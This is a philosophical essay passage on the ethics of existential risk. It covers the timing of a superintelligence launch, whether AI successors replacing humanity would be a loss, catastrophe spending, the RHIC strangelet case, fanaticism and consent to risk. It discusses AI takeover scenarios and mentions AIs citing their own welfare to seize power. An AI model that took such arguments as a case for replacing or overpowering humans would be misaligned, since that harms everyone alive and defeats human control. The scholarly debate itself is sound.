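The 0.28% limit is less reliable than it looks, because the planner's extreme caution comes mostly from the very high value the model gives to staying alive, and much less from the future generations in it. The model sets utility at zero when a person has just enough to survive. The published thresholds fit a starting consumption of about 47,000 times that minimum, as if an American could survive on a dollar a year. A year of life is then worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with 6 in Jones's work. Using Jones's figure in the same formula raises the highest acceptable risk from 0.28% to about 16%.

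Growiec and Prettner also ask what people would pay to remove the risk entirely. Even with θ at 1, people in the successful world would give up 87.5% of their consumption every year to avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction. At 30% growth, they would be back to their original consumption in seven years, which makes the figure less strange. But it doesn't show how much a government should spend, because no government can buy complete safety. Jones's estimates are more useful for that because they include a guess at what the spending would achieve.

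### Do AI successors count?

All the calculations so far treat an AI takeover that kills everyone as the end of all value. Barnett (2026) objects in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* that this is true of an asteroid but not of AI. The systems that destroyed humanity would still exist, and they might build a civilisation and spread to other stars. He calls this a catastrophe of replacement. It would be terrible for the eight billion people it killed, but it need not destroy the long-run future that Bostrom wanted to protect.

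Counting the replacement of humans by AI as a total loss is awkward for utilitarians in particular, because they have traditionally held that a being's capacity for welfare matters morally, rather than its species. If AI successors would live good lives, a utilitarian who takes this view is favouring humans for being human. The fact that everyone alive today would be gone doesn't justify the view either, because nearly all of them will be gone in a century or so anyway, and we do not usually think that the future loses its value as a result.

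Barnett concludes that we should weigh the risk to present people against what AI could do for them. He would accept a year's delay that lowered the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a decade's delay that lowered it by one. He says that nearly a billion people who might have been saved would die in that decade. That figure is too high, since 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 620 million in ten years, but this is still far more than the 80 million expected deaths among people alive now from one percentage point of extinction risk.

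The best reply is that the longtermist argument can work even if AIs replacing humans would not be a total loss. (Longtermists are especially concerned that humanity's long-term future goes well.) Denkenberger, commenting on Barnett's post, argues that a future run by AIs is extremely unlikely to be worth exactly as much as one run by humans, and that even a tiny difference would add up to an enormous one over billions of years.

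We can put this into Bostrom's formula. If a is the expected value of an AI-run future as a fraction of the value of a human-run one, then reducing the risk of takeover by one percentage point is worth a delay of (1 − a) × 10 million years. If there is a 50% chance that the AIs would have no welfare and a 50% chance that their future would be as good as ours, then a is 0.5 and the reduction is worth a delay of 5 million years. We could reject the ten-year delay on these grounds only if a were above 0.999999.

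It could be above 1, because AIs might be far more numerous than humans or capable of much greater happiness. A utilitarian would then have to regard our replacement as an improvement, since the gain would far outweigh the deaths of eight billion people. So Denkenberger has shown that the stakes are very large, but not whether replacing us would be good or bad. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that it is reasonable to assign significant probability to some of today's AIs having wellbeing. That is enough to make ignoring AI successors a mistake, but it doesn't come close to showing that they would be as well off as humans.

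*Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)* (2026) accepts that utilitarianism might justify human extinction if AIs are conscious. It proposes building AIs that are provably not conscious and have good reason to believe that they are not. This might make a takeover less likely, because such AIs could not cite their own welfare as a reason to seize power. But if they seized it anyway, the outcome would be worse than a takeover by conscious AIs, because nobody would be left whose life could go well.

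Barnett also argues that preventing a takeover now may just postpone one, in which case a delay would only give humans a little more time in charge. Denkenberger answers that the stakes remain astronomical even if humans are 99.9999999% likely to lose control eventually. That goes too far, because if preventing a takeover has a one-in-a-billion chance of securing human control for good, cutting the risk of takeover by one percentage point is worth less than four days of delay in Bostrom's formula. But if the chance is 1% and AI successors would be half as well off as humans, the same cut is still worth 50,000 years.

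In another comment, Toby Tremlett considers disasters that leave no successors. For example, someone might use AI to make a biological weapon that kills everyone before AIs can keep the power stations running. The asteroid comparison then holds, and the full 10 million years apply to that part of the risk.

Many people would prefer a human future even if an AI one contained more welfare. That view is consistent, but it departs from a simple utilitarian analysis by adding a value other than total welfare, namely the survival of humanity or of the things humans care about.

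Barnett also doubts that delay would make AI safer. Aircraft, lifts and anaesthesia became safer because people used them widely and fixed what went wrong. If a delay would not lower the risk at all, the longtermist case for it fails no matter how many future people there are. A commenter called titotal points out that this is a strange reason to speed things up, since it is harder to learn from experience when the technology is changing quickly.

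### What can a democratic government act on?

Even if the longtermist argument is right, and AI successors would be worth much less than a human future, a government that acted on the argument would face another difficulty. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, argue that it would justify too much. If the loss of future generations is overwhelmingly bad, almost any sacrifice by the present generation is worthwhile for a tiny reduction in existential risk. A government could pay researchers large salaries not to work on dangerous technology, or maintain underground colonies whose residents never meet anyone outside. Voters would remove a government that cut pensions and medical care to fund such measures.

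Shulman and Thornley conclude that democratic governments can't base their policy on the longtermist argument, and don't need to, because ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending far more than governments do. This conclusion has little bearing on whether the longtermist argument is true.

One calculation starts from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next century: a 10% existential risk from AI, a 3% existential risk from engineered pandemics, and a 5% chance of full-scale nuclear war. Together these give about a 17% risk of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people, or 1.85% per decade. An American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe during the next decade is then about 1%, ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

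The authors propose a package of measures that includes vaccines, better protective equipment, monitoring of waste water for new pathogens, arms control and research on AI safety. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to lower the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. The benefit to Americans works out as follows:

1. The lower risk saves 181,500 American lives in expectation.
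2. At $7 million per life, the lowest official figure they found, that is worth $1.27 trillion.
3. Discounted at 7% a year for ten years, it is worth $646 billion.

About 80% of the life-years saved would go to Americans already alive, so the benefit to them alone, $517 billion, is more than the cost. Shulman and Thornley think a reduction of 0.5 percentage points is more realistic, which would make the benefits over five times the cost. With the usual official value of a life, $11.8 million, and a 3% discount rate, the benefits would be over twenty times the cost.

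The weak point is the 0.1 percentage point reduction in risk, because that figure is a judgment rather than a measurement. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking the reader to imagine a thousand possible versions of our world and to agree that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one. On their cautious figures, the package would break even if it lowered the risk by about 0.06 percentage points. The AI part would break even if it lowered the risk by about 1 in 65,000, because they allow only $10 billion for it.

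They also claim that this policy would lower existential risk by almost as much as a longtermist one. The most effective measures already pass the ordinary cost-benefit test, and once they are in place, less risk remains for later measures to remove. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen starts to spread, and a 10% chance that it ends civilisation if it does. The total risk is 1%. A measure that halves either factor removes half a percentage point, but a second measure that halves the other removes only a quarter of a percentage point.

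Some measures would do little for people alive today, such as refuges from which a few survivors could rebuild. One proposal would let voters pay for these out of concern for future generations. If Americans were willing to give $5 a year each, the government could spend $1.65 billion annually. People may be open to persuasion about the importance of future generations. In one survey, the share who thought extinction uniquely bad, and not just slightly worse than near-extinction, rose from 23% to 50% when researchers prompted them to consider the long-term consequences. It reached 77% when researchers asked participants to suppose that future life would be much better than life now.

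This argument works well for spending, where a present-focused utilitarian and a longtermist want many of the same things, but much less well for the timing of superintelligence. A safety programme costs present people some money but also protects them. Many of them could die because of a long delay, and Shulman and Thornley count lost cures among the burdens of a strong longtermist policy. The two kinds of utilitarian can therefore agree on this year's safety budget but favour launch dates millions of years apart.

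Barnett rejects a ten-year delay in exchange for one percentage point less risk. A utilitarian who counts only people alive today should reject it too, as should one who counts everybody but discounts the future by more than about 0.1% a year, whether from impatience or because some other disaster may come first. One who counts everybody and discounts by less should accept the delay, unless she expects AI successors to do at least as well as we would. All of them are maximising expected welfare, but their verdicts depend on whose welfare counts and how much it counts when it lies far in the future.

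## Can expected value be trusted when the chance of disaster is tiny or unknown?

Most of the calculations for advanced AI used risks of 1% or more. Physicists had to consider a much smaller risk in 1999, when Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York was about to open the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together at nearly the speed of light. Some people feared that it would destroy the Earth, so physicists published upper limits on the probability, which anyone could multiply by the number of people alive.

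### The killer strangelet

In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues considered three possible disasters: a black hole, a collapse of empty space into a lower-energy state, and a strangelet. A strangelet is a hypothetical lump of matter that contains many strange quarks, particles that ordinary atoms lack. A negatively charged strangelet would attract and absorb atomic nuclei. It would grow, sink to the centre of the Earth and perhaps consume the whole planet, leaving a ball about 100 metres in radius.

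For this to happen, strange matter would have to be stable in bulk, small lumps of it would have to last long enough to do harm, the collider would have to be able to make such a lump, and the lump would have to be negatively charged. Jaffe and his co-authors reported that experts thought each of these unlikely. They also cited as evidence the Moon's survival through billions of years of cosmic ray impacts.

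The lunar evidence has a gap. A strangelet made by a cosmic ray would hit the Moon at enormous speed and probably break up, whereas one made in a collider might be almost at rest. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, therefore looked at cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. Slow strangelets from those collisions would drift into the gas that forms stars, and the stars would later blow up. Astronomers see too few exploding stars for this to be common, which limits the chance of a dangerous strangelet to 10⁻¹⁹ per collision. Over the collider's planned ten years, the limit is

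10⁻¹⁹ × 2 × 10¹⁰ collisions a year × 10 years = 2 × 10⁻⁸

or one in 50 million. The three physicists called this safe and stringent.

### 120 expected deaths

The Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent disagreed. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003), first circulated in 2000, he multiplied the limit by a world population of 6 billion and got 120 expected deaths. He thought it clear that no government would have approved a collider certain to kill 120 people. The most cautious limit in the revised review by Jaffe's group, 1 in 100,000, allows 60,000 expected deaths. In the first version, the group had described a limit of about 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error".

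These figures show only how much risk the astronomical evidence fails to exclude, not how many people RHIC would kill. Kent accepted that the true risk is zero if current physics is right, but he objected that several physicists had offered the limits as sufficient reassurance by themselves. He argued that to judge whether the limits are sufficient, we should ask whether we would go ahead if the risk were as high as they allow.

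De Rújula called it "absurd" to multiply the probability of disaster by the world's population. Kent defends multiplying by assuming that killing many people is at least as bad, per person, as killing one, and that society is not fond of gambling with lives. If both assumptions hold, a one-in-50-million chance of killing 6 billion people is at least as bad as the certain death of 120, so anyone who rejects the multiplication has to say which assumption is wrong.

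Jaffe's group had the better answer that they did not need the limits. In their revised review, they relied on theoretical reasons for thinking dangerous strangelets impossible, and declined to say what risk would be acceptable. Kent did not try to refute those reasons. But he believed that the US government had approved the collider partly because of the first version, and he found no sign that Brookhaven had sought approval again after the revision.

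### How strict should the limit be?

Kent looked for a standard in British policy on radioactive waste, which aimed to keep the risk of a fatal accident below one in a million a year, typically for a handful of people. If five people are at risk of dying together, this allows 5 × 10⁻⁶ expected deaths a year. For a catastrophe that would kill 6 billion people to stay within that number, its probability must be below about 10⁻¹⁵ a year. If we also count 10¹⁷ future lives, roughly what the Earth could support over the next billion years, the limit falls to 10⁻²².

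Kent conceded that limits like these may be too strict because they ignore benefits. Critics make the same complaint about some versions of the precautionary principle. At a risk of 10⁻¹⁵ a year, ten years of collisions would cause 0.00006 expected deaths. A one-in-a-billion chance that the results lead to a discovery that saves 100,000 lives would outweigh this. A regulator who enforced the limit would then forbid an experiment that does more good than harm on average.

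Even the full 120 expected deaths might be worth accepting for a one-in-a-thousand chance of saving 200,000 people. But as Kent pointed out, a cost-benefit argument can show only that the benefits justify a risk, not that the risk is negligible. Brookhaven's defenders had not argued that the physics was worth 120 lives, and the public might well have rejected the argument if they had.

Some officials preferred to compare the collider with natural dangers. Under the "asteroid test", a new extinction risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the risk from a large asteroid, which Kent put at around one in a billion a year. The published upper limit on the risk from RHIC, two in a billion a year, narrowly fails this test. Kent thought the test was bad anyway, because an industry that killed 10,000 bystanders a year could not excuse itself by saying that far more people die of natural causes.

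### When the safety argument may be wrong

A very low figure for a risk depends on an argument, and the argument may contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, put this into a formula. Let X be the catastrophe, A the possibility that the safety argument is sound, and ¬A the possibility that it is flawed. Then

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given ¬A) × P(¬A)

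A safety report gives only the probability of catastrophe if its argument is sound. Suppose that probability is one in a billion, but the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed the chance of catastrophe is also one in a thousand. The possibility that the argument is sound then adds about 10⁻⁹ to the total risk, and the possibility that it is flawed adds 10⁻⁶, so the total is about a thousand times the reported risk. If the catastrophe would kill a population of 6.5 billion, expected deaths rise from 6.5 to about 6,500.

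A one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious flaw is not pessimistic. Ord and his co-authors cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. The strangelet calculation had about 30 steps, so a 1-in-10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance overall. In 1954, the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had overlooked a reaction involving lithium-7.

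The RHIC safety case contained a flaw. It treated the survival of the Earth and the stars around it as evidence of safety, but observers can only exist where planets have survived, so they would see this even in a universe where most planets are destroyed. The collider had been running for five years before Nick Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark corrected the mistake. They put the risk of disaster below 10⁻¹² a year, so the mistake turned out to be harmless.

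The smaller the reported risk, the less its exact value matters. Jaffe and colleagues put the chance of RHIC collapsing the vacuum below 2 × 10⁻³⁶. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) records that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a chance below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), RHIC's larger successor near Geneva. Nobody should be that confident of having made no mistake, so almost all of the remaining risk is in the second term of the formula.

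But nobody knows one number in that term, the chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed. Ord and his co-authors calculate that if we would accept 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC, and its safety argument has only a 1-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, this number must be below 0.15% for the LHC to be acceptable. They think assuming this without further argument would be too bold.

But a flaw in a safety argument is not itself evidence of danger. Even if the astronomical evidence about strangelets proved worthless, a disaster would still require all four unlikely conditions to hold. Suppose that each has a 1% chance and that they are independent. The chance that all four hold is then 10⁻⁸, and if the astronomical argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, the expected number of deaths is only 0.06. If the same misunderstanding of strange matter would make several conditions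 true together, so that the combined chance is 1 in 10,000, the expected number is 600. The formula is correct in both cases, but physicists still have to judge how likely the conditions are to hold together.

Additional arguments help if they are independent. Two independent arguments that each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed have only a one-in-a-million chance of both being flawed. The LHC's defenders used three arguments: that tiny black holes would evaporate, that stable ones would be unlikely to lose their charge as they would have to in order to be dangerous, and that the dangerous kinds would already have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars.

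Critics worried that the formula would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. Ord and his co-authors reply that, without a plausible mechanism, holding on to the pencil is just as likely to end the world, so the two risks cancel out. The strangelet risk was different because physicists could describe how a strangelet would destroy the Earth, and nobody had an equally specific account of how switching the collider off would do so.

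Disagreement among experts has the same effect as doubt about an argument. If nine experts out of ten put a risk at one in a billion and the tenth puts it at 1%, an analyst who trusts them all equally must use the average, which is about 0.1%. The nine could lower their estimate to one in a trillion without noticeably changing the average. The decision therefore depends almost entirely on how much the analyst trusts the tenth expert.

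### Fanaticism

Expected value has a more general problem, which philosophers call fanaticism. Even an extremely unlikely outcome can dominate the decision if enough is at stake. With 10¹⁷ future lives at stake, lowering the risk of extinction by 10⁻¹⁵ is worth 100 lives in expectation. By a plain analysis that counts all those lives equally, it would be worth letting 99 people die today to achieve that. Refusing to extrapolate so far ahead, as the economist Matt Clancy does, avoids this case, but the same problem arises whenever the stakes are large enough.

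*In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2022) describes a donor choosing between two charities for a $2,000 donation. One would certainly use it to prevent a death from malaria. The other studies an exotic form of matter that might sustain infinitely many happy lives in the distant future, and the donation has a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of making this succeed. Expected value favours the research. Wilkinson's first reaction is "surely not", but he argues that we should accept this kind of conclusion.

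In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) show why it is hard to avoid staking everything on a tiny chance of an enormous prize. In their example, you are dying and hold a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a 99.9% chance of ten years, then a 99.8% chance of 100 years, and so on. Each swap multiplies the prize by ten and cuts the chance of winning by a tenth of a per cent, so it looks like a very good deal. After 50,000 swaps, your chance of winning anything is below 1 in 10²¹, and you die that night.

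We can avoid this result only by refusing one of the swaps, however much larger the next prize is, or by denying that the last ticket is better than the first if each is better than the one before. Beckstead and Thomas call refusing a swap "timidity" and accepting the final ticket "recklessness", and they find both hard to believe.

### Three ways out and what they cost

The simplest solution is to ignore any outcome whose probability is below some threshold, but the result then depends on how we divide up the outcomes. Suppose the threshold is one in 100 million. The published limit for RHIC was one in 50 million over ten years, which is too high to ignore, but only one in 500 million for a single year. A laboratory could therefore have the risk ignored by seeking approval one year at a time, even though the total risk over ten years would be the same.

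Beckstead and Thomas repair the rule by ignoring the best and worst extremes of each option taken together, except to break ties. But the threshold still has the strange result that saving one life with a probability just above it is at least as good as saving any number of lives with a probability just below it. People's natural tendency to ignore small risks doesn't justify the rule either. In a study Wilkinson cites, many people considered an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk, which is surely a mistake.

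Another way out is to put a ceiling on utility. If the first ten billion years of happy life bring a person almost to the ceiling, the devil's later prizes add almost nothing. But that person would then refuse to raise the prize for heads in a coin toss from 10¹⁰ to 10⁸⁰ happy years if doing so added one second of misery on tails. If the ceiling applies to the value of the whole world, what we should do now also depends on how much good happened in ancient Egypt or in distant galaxies, because that affects how close the world already is to the ceiling. Wilkinson defends this last objection against recent critics in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*.

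A ceiling on utility alone also does little to reduce worries about disaster, because it limits how much we can gain but not how much we can lose. In Growiec and Prettner's model, it made the planner accept less extinction risk. We could ignore a tiny chance of immense suffering only if utility also had a floor, so that beyond some point more suffering hardly mattered. Beckstead and Thomas are especially sceptical of that, and most people would probably agree with them.

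The third way out is risk aversion, which gives extra weight to an option's worse outcomes. In the philosopher Lara Buchak's theory, decision-makers do this by adjusting the probabilities. One simple version squares the chance of doing at least as well as a given outcome. A one-in-a-million chance of an enormous benefit then counts as one in a trillion, but a large enough benefit still outweighs everything else unless utility also has a ceiling. Risk aversion makes unlikely disasters count for more. Squaring the chance that the Earth survives RHIC roughly doubles the weight of the catastrophe, so the 120 expected deaths count as about 240.

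Accepting fanaticism also has problems. Imagine a gamble with a 1/2 chance of 2 units of value, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8, and so on forever. Its expected value is infinite, so whatever prize you win, you should want to give it back and play again. By the same reasoning, any chance of an infinite reward, however small, is better than any finite good. Wilkinson thinks the alternatives are worse. The rules give different answers mainly when probabilities are extremely small, so a more useful question for decisions about technology is how small each technology's risks are.

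### Which technologies have tiny risks?

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) answers the charge of fanaticism, as it applies to AI, by pointing out that the claimed probabilities are "very far from tiny". These probabilities come from expert judgement, which the paper says is unavoidable since doing nothing is also a choice. The table compares Toby Ord's estimates for AI and pandemics with some much smaller risks.

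| Danger | Probability | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| RHIC collapses the vacuum | below 2 × 10⁻³⁶ | Count of natural collisions |
| RHIC makes a killer strangelet | below 2 × 10⁻⁸ in ten years | Rate of exploding stars |
| A 10 km asteroid hits the Earth | about 10⁻⁸ a year | Astronomical estimate |
| Engineered pandemic destroys humanity's future | 3% this century | Ord's judgement |
| AI destroys humanity's future | 10% this century | Ord's judgement |

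The problems with fanaticism affect the collider but not a 10% risk from AI. Nobody proposes to ignore a 10% chance of death, and adding a one-in-100,000 chance for a mistake in the argument would only raise it to 10.001%. The 10% estimate could still be much too high or much too low. If there is a 50% chance that the reasoning behind it is worthless, and we would say 1% without it, the risk is 5.5%. That is about 20 times the highest immediate risk that Growiec and Prettner's planner would accept, but far below most of Bostrom's break-even figures. For AI, the choice between those models matters much more than the rule for small probabilities.

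Biotechnology is harder to classify, because the risk of the whole field can be large while the risk of each experiment is small. Suppose that Ord's 3% came entirely from 10,000 equally dangerous experiments. Each would carry a risk of about three in a million, which amounts to 24,000 expected deaths with 8 billion people alive. That happens to be the risk limit that the physicist Arthur Compton reportedly set for the first atomic bomb tests, when scientists worried about igniting the atmosphere. A regulator who ignored every risk below 1 in 100,000 would approve all 10,000 experiments and so accept the full 3% risk.

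The same is true of efforts to make a technology safer. A research project that lowers the risk of extinction from AI by one in 100 million saves an expected 80 lives among people alive today. Funding it isn't fanatical, because a million such projects would together lower the risk by one percentage point. Fanaticism becomes a worry when everyone's efforts combined have almost no chance of mattering, and the calculation favours them only because the imagined future is so large.

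## Is it wrong to risk people's lives without their consent?

Kent treated a tiny chance of killing everyone as equivalent to the certain death of 120 people. Bostrom's comparison of launching superintelligence now with never launching it uses the same reasoning with much larger numbers. His probability of catastrophe can also be read as the expected share of humanity that dies, so a model in which a 97% chance of killing everyone is acceptable also makes the certain death of 97% of people acceptable.

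### Killing 97% for the sake of 3%

If a machine could give 3% of people 1,400 more years of life by killing everyone else today, the average person could expect 0.03 × 1,400 = 42 more years. That is two more than the 40 they can expect now, so switching the machine on would be the better choice under the model. A critic of the paper expected nearly everyone to find this horrible, and asked why the gamble on superintelligence should be any better when the calculation is the same.

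Bostrom replied that his first model shows only when a launch raises life expectancy, not when it is acceptable, and that his later models are more cautious. But the objection applies to those models too, with smaller percentages. In his timing model, if the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, the best time to launch is when the risk is still 32%, and the equivalent massacre would kill nearly a third of humanity.

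If the machine picks its victims at random, the massacre gives each person the same expected years of life as the gamble does. But this calculation leaves out other differences between the two. The massacre leaves about 240 million people who can have children, whereas the gamble has a 97% chance of leaving nobody. Anyone who cares even slightly about future generations therefore has a reason to think the gamble is worse. On the other hand, the gamble gives everyone the same fate, while the massacre gives a few people centuries of life and the rest nothing. The massacre also requires someone to set out to kill people.

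In reply, Bostrom suggested that running a lottery of killing may be morally different from allowing technological progress to continue, even if the consequences were exactly parallel. He also noted that some egalitarians care about unequal outcomes as well as unequal chances.

These are good answers, but a simple utilitarian analysis can't use them because it counts only total welfare. And if it matters how people come to die, it also matters whether launching a superintelligence actively endangers them. A government that declines to ban superintelligence may be letting progress continue, but a company that switches one on, believing that it has a 32% chance of killing everyone, is endangering people by its own act, as a drunk driver does, even though it doesn't intend anyone's death.

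### The taxi and the bridge

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, compares AI developers to a taxi driver. In his example, you are in a taxi with your two closest relatives when a bridge ahead begins to lift, and the driver asks whether he should try to jump the gap. The jump would save five minutes but has a 1% chance of killing all four of you. You would refuse. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, was then deciding whether to release GPT-5. He did not know the probability of disaster, he would be endangering eight billion people instead of four, and he had asked few or none of them. Häggström thinks each difference gives Altman a stronger duty of restraint than the driver has.

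The taxi example is limited as a test of consent, because the plain analysis also rejects the jump. Saving five minutes is worth risking 40 years of life only if the chance of death is below about one in 4 million. Consent is easier to isolate when the calculation favours the risk. Suppose everyone in the car has been poisoned, and each has a 5% chance of dying if they wait for the bridge. In that case, jumping makes sense. But if the driver jumps after his passengers have told him not to, he still wrongs them, even if they all reach the hospital. This version is also closer to Bostrom's view of our situation, in which everyone is already dying.

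Häggström (2026) argues that Bostrom ignores what people actually want, including what they want for others. Bostrom does consider people's concern for one another, but thinks it roughly cancels out, since the young love their grandparents just as the old love their grandchildren. Häggström replies that this covers only people alive today, while he also cares about future generations. He considers it paternalistic to dismiss people's refusal of the gamble as confusion. He doesn't oppose all paternalism, but he opposes trying to extend people's lives at a 95% risk of killing everyone.

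Bostrom gives a more careful account of why people's stated preferences may differ from their interests. They may misunderstand those interests, or say what sounds respectable. They may also disagree with him about how dangerous AI is, or care about a grandchild or people not yet born. Only some of these reasons involve a mistake. A grandmother who would gain from an early AI launch but wants to wait for her grandchild's sake isn't confused. It makes little sense to overrule her for her own good, because her own benefit isn't why she wants to wait.

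### Asking eight billion people

Medicine already handles cases like the poisoned passengers by requiring doctors to explain the risks of an operation and letting the patient refuse it. Bostrom's comparison with heart surgery is persuasive partly because we imagine the patient making this choice herself. A surgeon may not operate on patients who refuse, even if operating on the whole ward would make the average patient live longer.

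Informed consent is harder to apply to superintelligence, because nobody can launch it only for those who agree. Häggström cites Hansson's dilemma that if everyone has a veto, a single refusal stops the project, and technological progress ends. If people have no veto, they cannot opt out, and Hansson thinks it inappropriate to call the result informed consent. Häggström concludes that the medical rule does not suit large engineering projects.

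He asks instead for democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. He thinks this consent is necessary even if nothing goes catastrophically wrong, because successful AI development would also transform work and the rest of society. In 2026, Häggström added that the approval of a solid majority of the world's population is a reasonable minimum.

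This is a sensible proposal, but it replaces an individual right with a collective decision. If 70% of people vote for a launch, the other 2.4 billion are put in danger without their consent. If 70% vote against, some of the minority lose what may be their only chance of living more than a few months. A vote is a fair way to settle a question that must have the same answer for everyone, but it leaves open how people should vote, and a voter who trusted Bostrom's numbers could vote to launch. No existing institution could hold such a vote either, and an American election would leave out about 96% of humanity.

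A vote should also ask about the total risk from AI, not the risk from each new model. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses "Faust parameter" to mean the highest probability of extinction that a person would accept from continued AI development, and puts his own at 2%. Häggström doesn't give a number for his, but says it is far below the double-digit risk he thinks we face. He warns against applying the number to each new model separately. With a 2% risk each time, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases, which is far more risk than people accept when they agree to 2% for AI as a whole.

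Scientists have risked people's lives without their consent before. During the Manhattan Project, three physicists studied whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. They found this very unlikely but called further work "highly desirable". The first test took place in July 1945, and most of the people it might have killed did not know about the bomb or the possible danger.

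### When does a risk violate a right?

Many people would say that the test, or launching superintelligence, violates everyone's right not to be killed. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick defended strong rights of this kind but saw a problem with applying them to risk. Killing someone violates this right, and he asked how small a chance of killing them would also violate it.

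If it is wrong to impose any chance of death on people without their consent, ordinary life is forbidden. Decker, in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that we may run somebody over on the way to work, or give them flu by talking to them. If it is wrong only when death is certain, people may play Russian roulette with strangers. Nozick considered a probability cutoff that is stricter for worse harms, but found no principled way to set it within a theory of rights. He also considered letting people impose risks if they compensate the victims. That could work for broken windows, but human extinction would leave nobody to pay or receive compensation.

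Decker infers that people who believe in strict moral rules could hardly oppose advanced AI without hypocrisy. His examples, driving and conversation, show that risking someone's death isn't always wrong, but not that every such risk is allowed. The risks in his examples are small, nearly everyone imposes them on everyone else, and nearly everyone benefits from the activities.

Hansson built an ethical test on this difference in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003). Under this test, each person has a right not to be exposed to risk, but others may override it if the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. I may endanger you slightly by driving to work because you may do the same to me, and we both benefit from cars.

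Nuclear power shows how these views differ in practice. *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk*, a collection of official safety limits, gives the American limit on the chance of a large radiation release as one in 100,000 per reactor per year. Suppose a reactor at this limit runs for 60 years next to a town, and that a large release would give one resident in a hundred a fatal cancer. The chance of a release over the 60 years is about 0.06%, so each resident's risk of dying from one is about 6 in a million.

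A strict right not to be endangered would forbid the reactor, while a cutoff of one in 10,000 would easily allow it. The same collection lists that cutoff for the lifetime cancer risk that air pollution may impose on people living near a plant. Allowing the reactor on this basis seems reasonable, but the number comes from regulators, not from a theory of rights. Hansson's test also requires us to ask what the town gets in return. If it shares in the electricity and the taxes, and other places accept their share of dangerous industry, the reactor may be acceptable. If all the power goes to a distant city and the town gets only the danger, the reactor is unacceptable even at a risk of 6 in a million.

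For superintelligence, any cutoff close to the one for air pollution would rule out a 1% risk as well as a 20% one, reversing Bostrom's verdict. Hansson's test is more flexible and mostly changes the terms on which anyone may launch. A farmer in a poor country would face the same risk of extinction as an American executive, with no guarantee of getting the new medicine. This is unfair, whatever the average life expectancy. Binding promises to share the benefits and a real say for the people exposed could make it much fairer.

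### Chances beforehand and deaths afterwards

Hansson's requirement that the system work to each person's advantage resembles contractualism, whose best-known defender is T. M. Scanlon. On this view, an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it. Contractualists compare people's complaints one at a time, so a million small gains cannot add up to outweigh one person's death. The view therefore rules out the machine that kills 97% of people, and would rule it out even if it killed only one person.

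When a harm is only possible, we can judge a person's complaint by their prospects beforehand or by the outcome afterwards. Suppose the reactor's sole advantage is cheaper electricity. Beforehand, a resident faces a 6-in-a-million chance of death, which is worth about $55 if a statistical life is valued at $9.1 million, so anyone who saves more than that over 60 years gets a good deal. Afterwards, somebody might have died of cancer so that other people could have lower bills. That person's complaint is far stronger than anyone else's, so building the reactor seems wrong. But the same reasoning would also rule out much else, including air travel and most building work, because in a large population somebody nearly always dies.

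In *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015), Johann Frick defends judging a risky act by each person's prospects beforehand. This seems to permit terrible things. Suppose a disease will kill a thousand children unless doctors find a cure by performing a fatal experiment on one of them, chosen by lot. Beforehand, the lottery raises every child's chance of survival from zero to 99.9%. Frick answers that people must be able to justify each step of what they do. Once the lot has been drawn, the doctors would have to justify the experiment to the chosen child, and they can't. A vaccine that fails one child in a thousand passes this test, because giving it involves no step that the doctors couldn't justify to each child.

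This gives Bostrom a principled version of his reply about the massacre. In a lottery of killing, at some stage someone must kill a particular person who has everything to lose. A launch that either kills everyone or saves everyone has no such stage, so Frick's rule can prohibit the lottery without prohibiting the launch.

If we judge by people's prospects, and Bostrom's figures are right, contractualism barely changes his comparison between launching and never launching, since a launch at a 20% risk raises everyone's life expectancy. When to launch is more contentious. Under his timing formula, if a 20% risk falls by 10% a year, a child with 75 years left gains about 40 expected years from a six-year wait, while someone with ten years left loses about 430. The older person has the stronger complaint, so contractualism favors an early launch, even though the child would do better to wait.

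Judging by outcomes gives a stranger result, because a contractualist could then in one respect object more strongly to a launch that kills a third of humanity than to one that kills everyone. The usual complaint is that some people were sacrificed for other people's benefit. That complaint applies if a third die and the rest live for centuries, but not if everyone dies, because then nobody has gained at anyone else's expense. Contractualism is a theory of what we owe one another, and it doesn't explain very well why extinction would be especially bad.

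### Are refusals fair to the dying?

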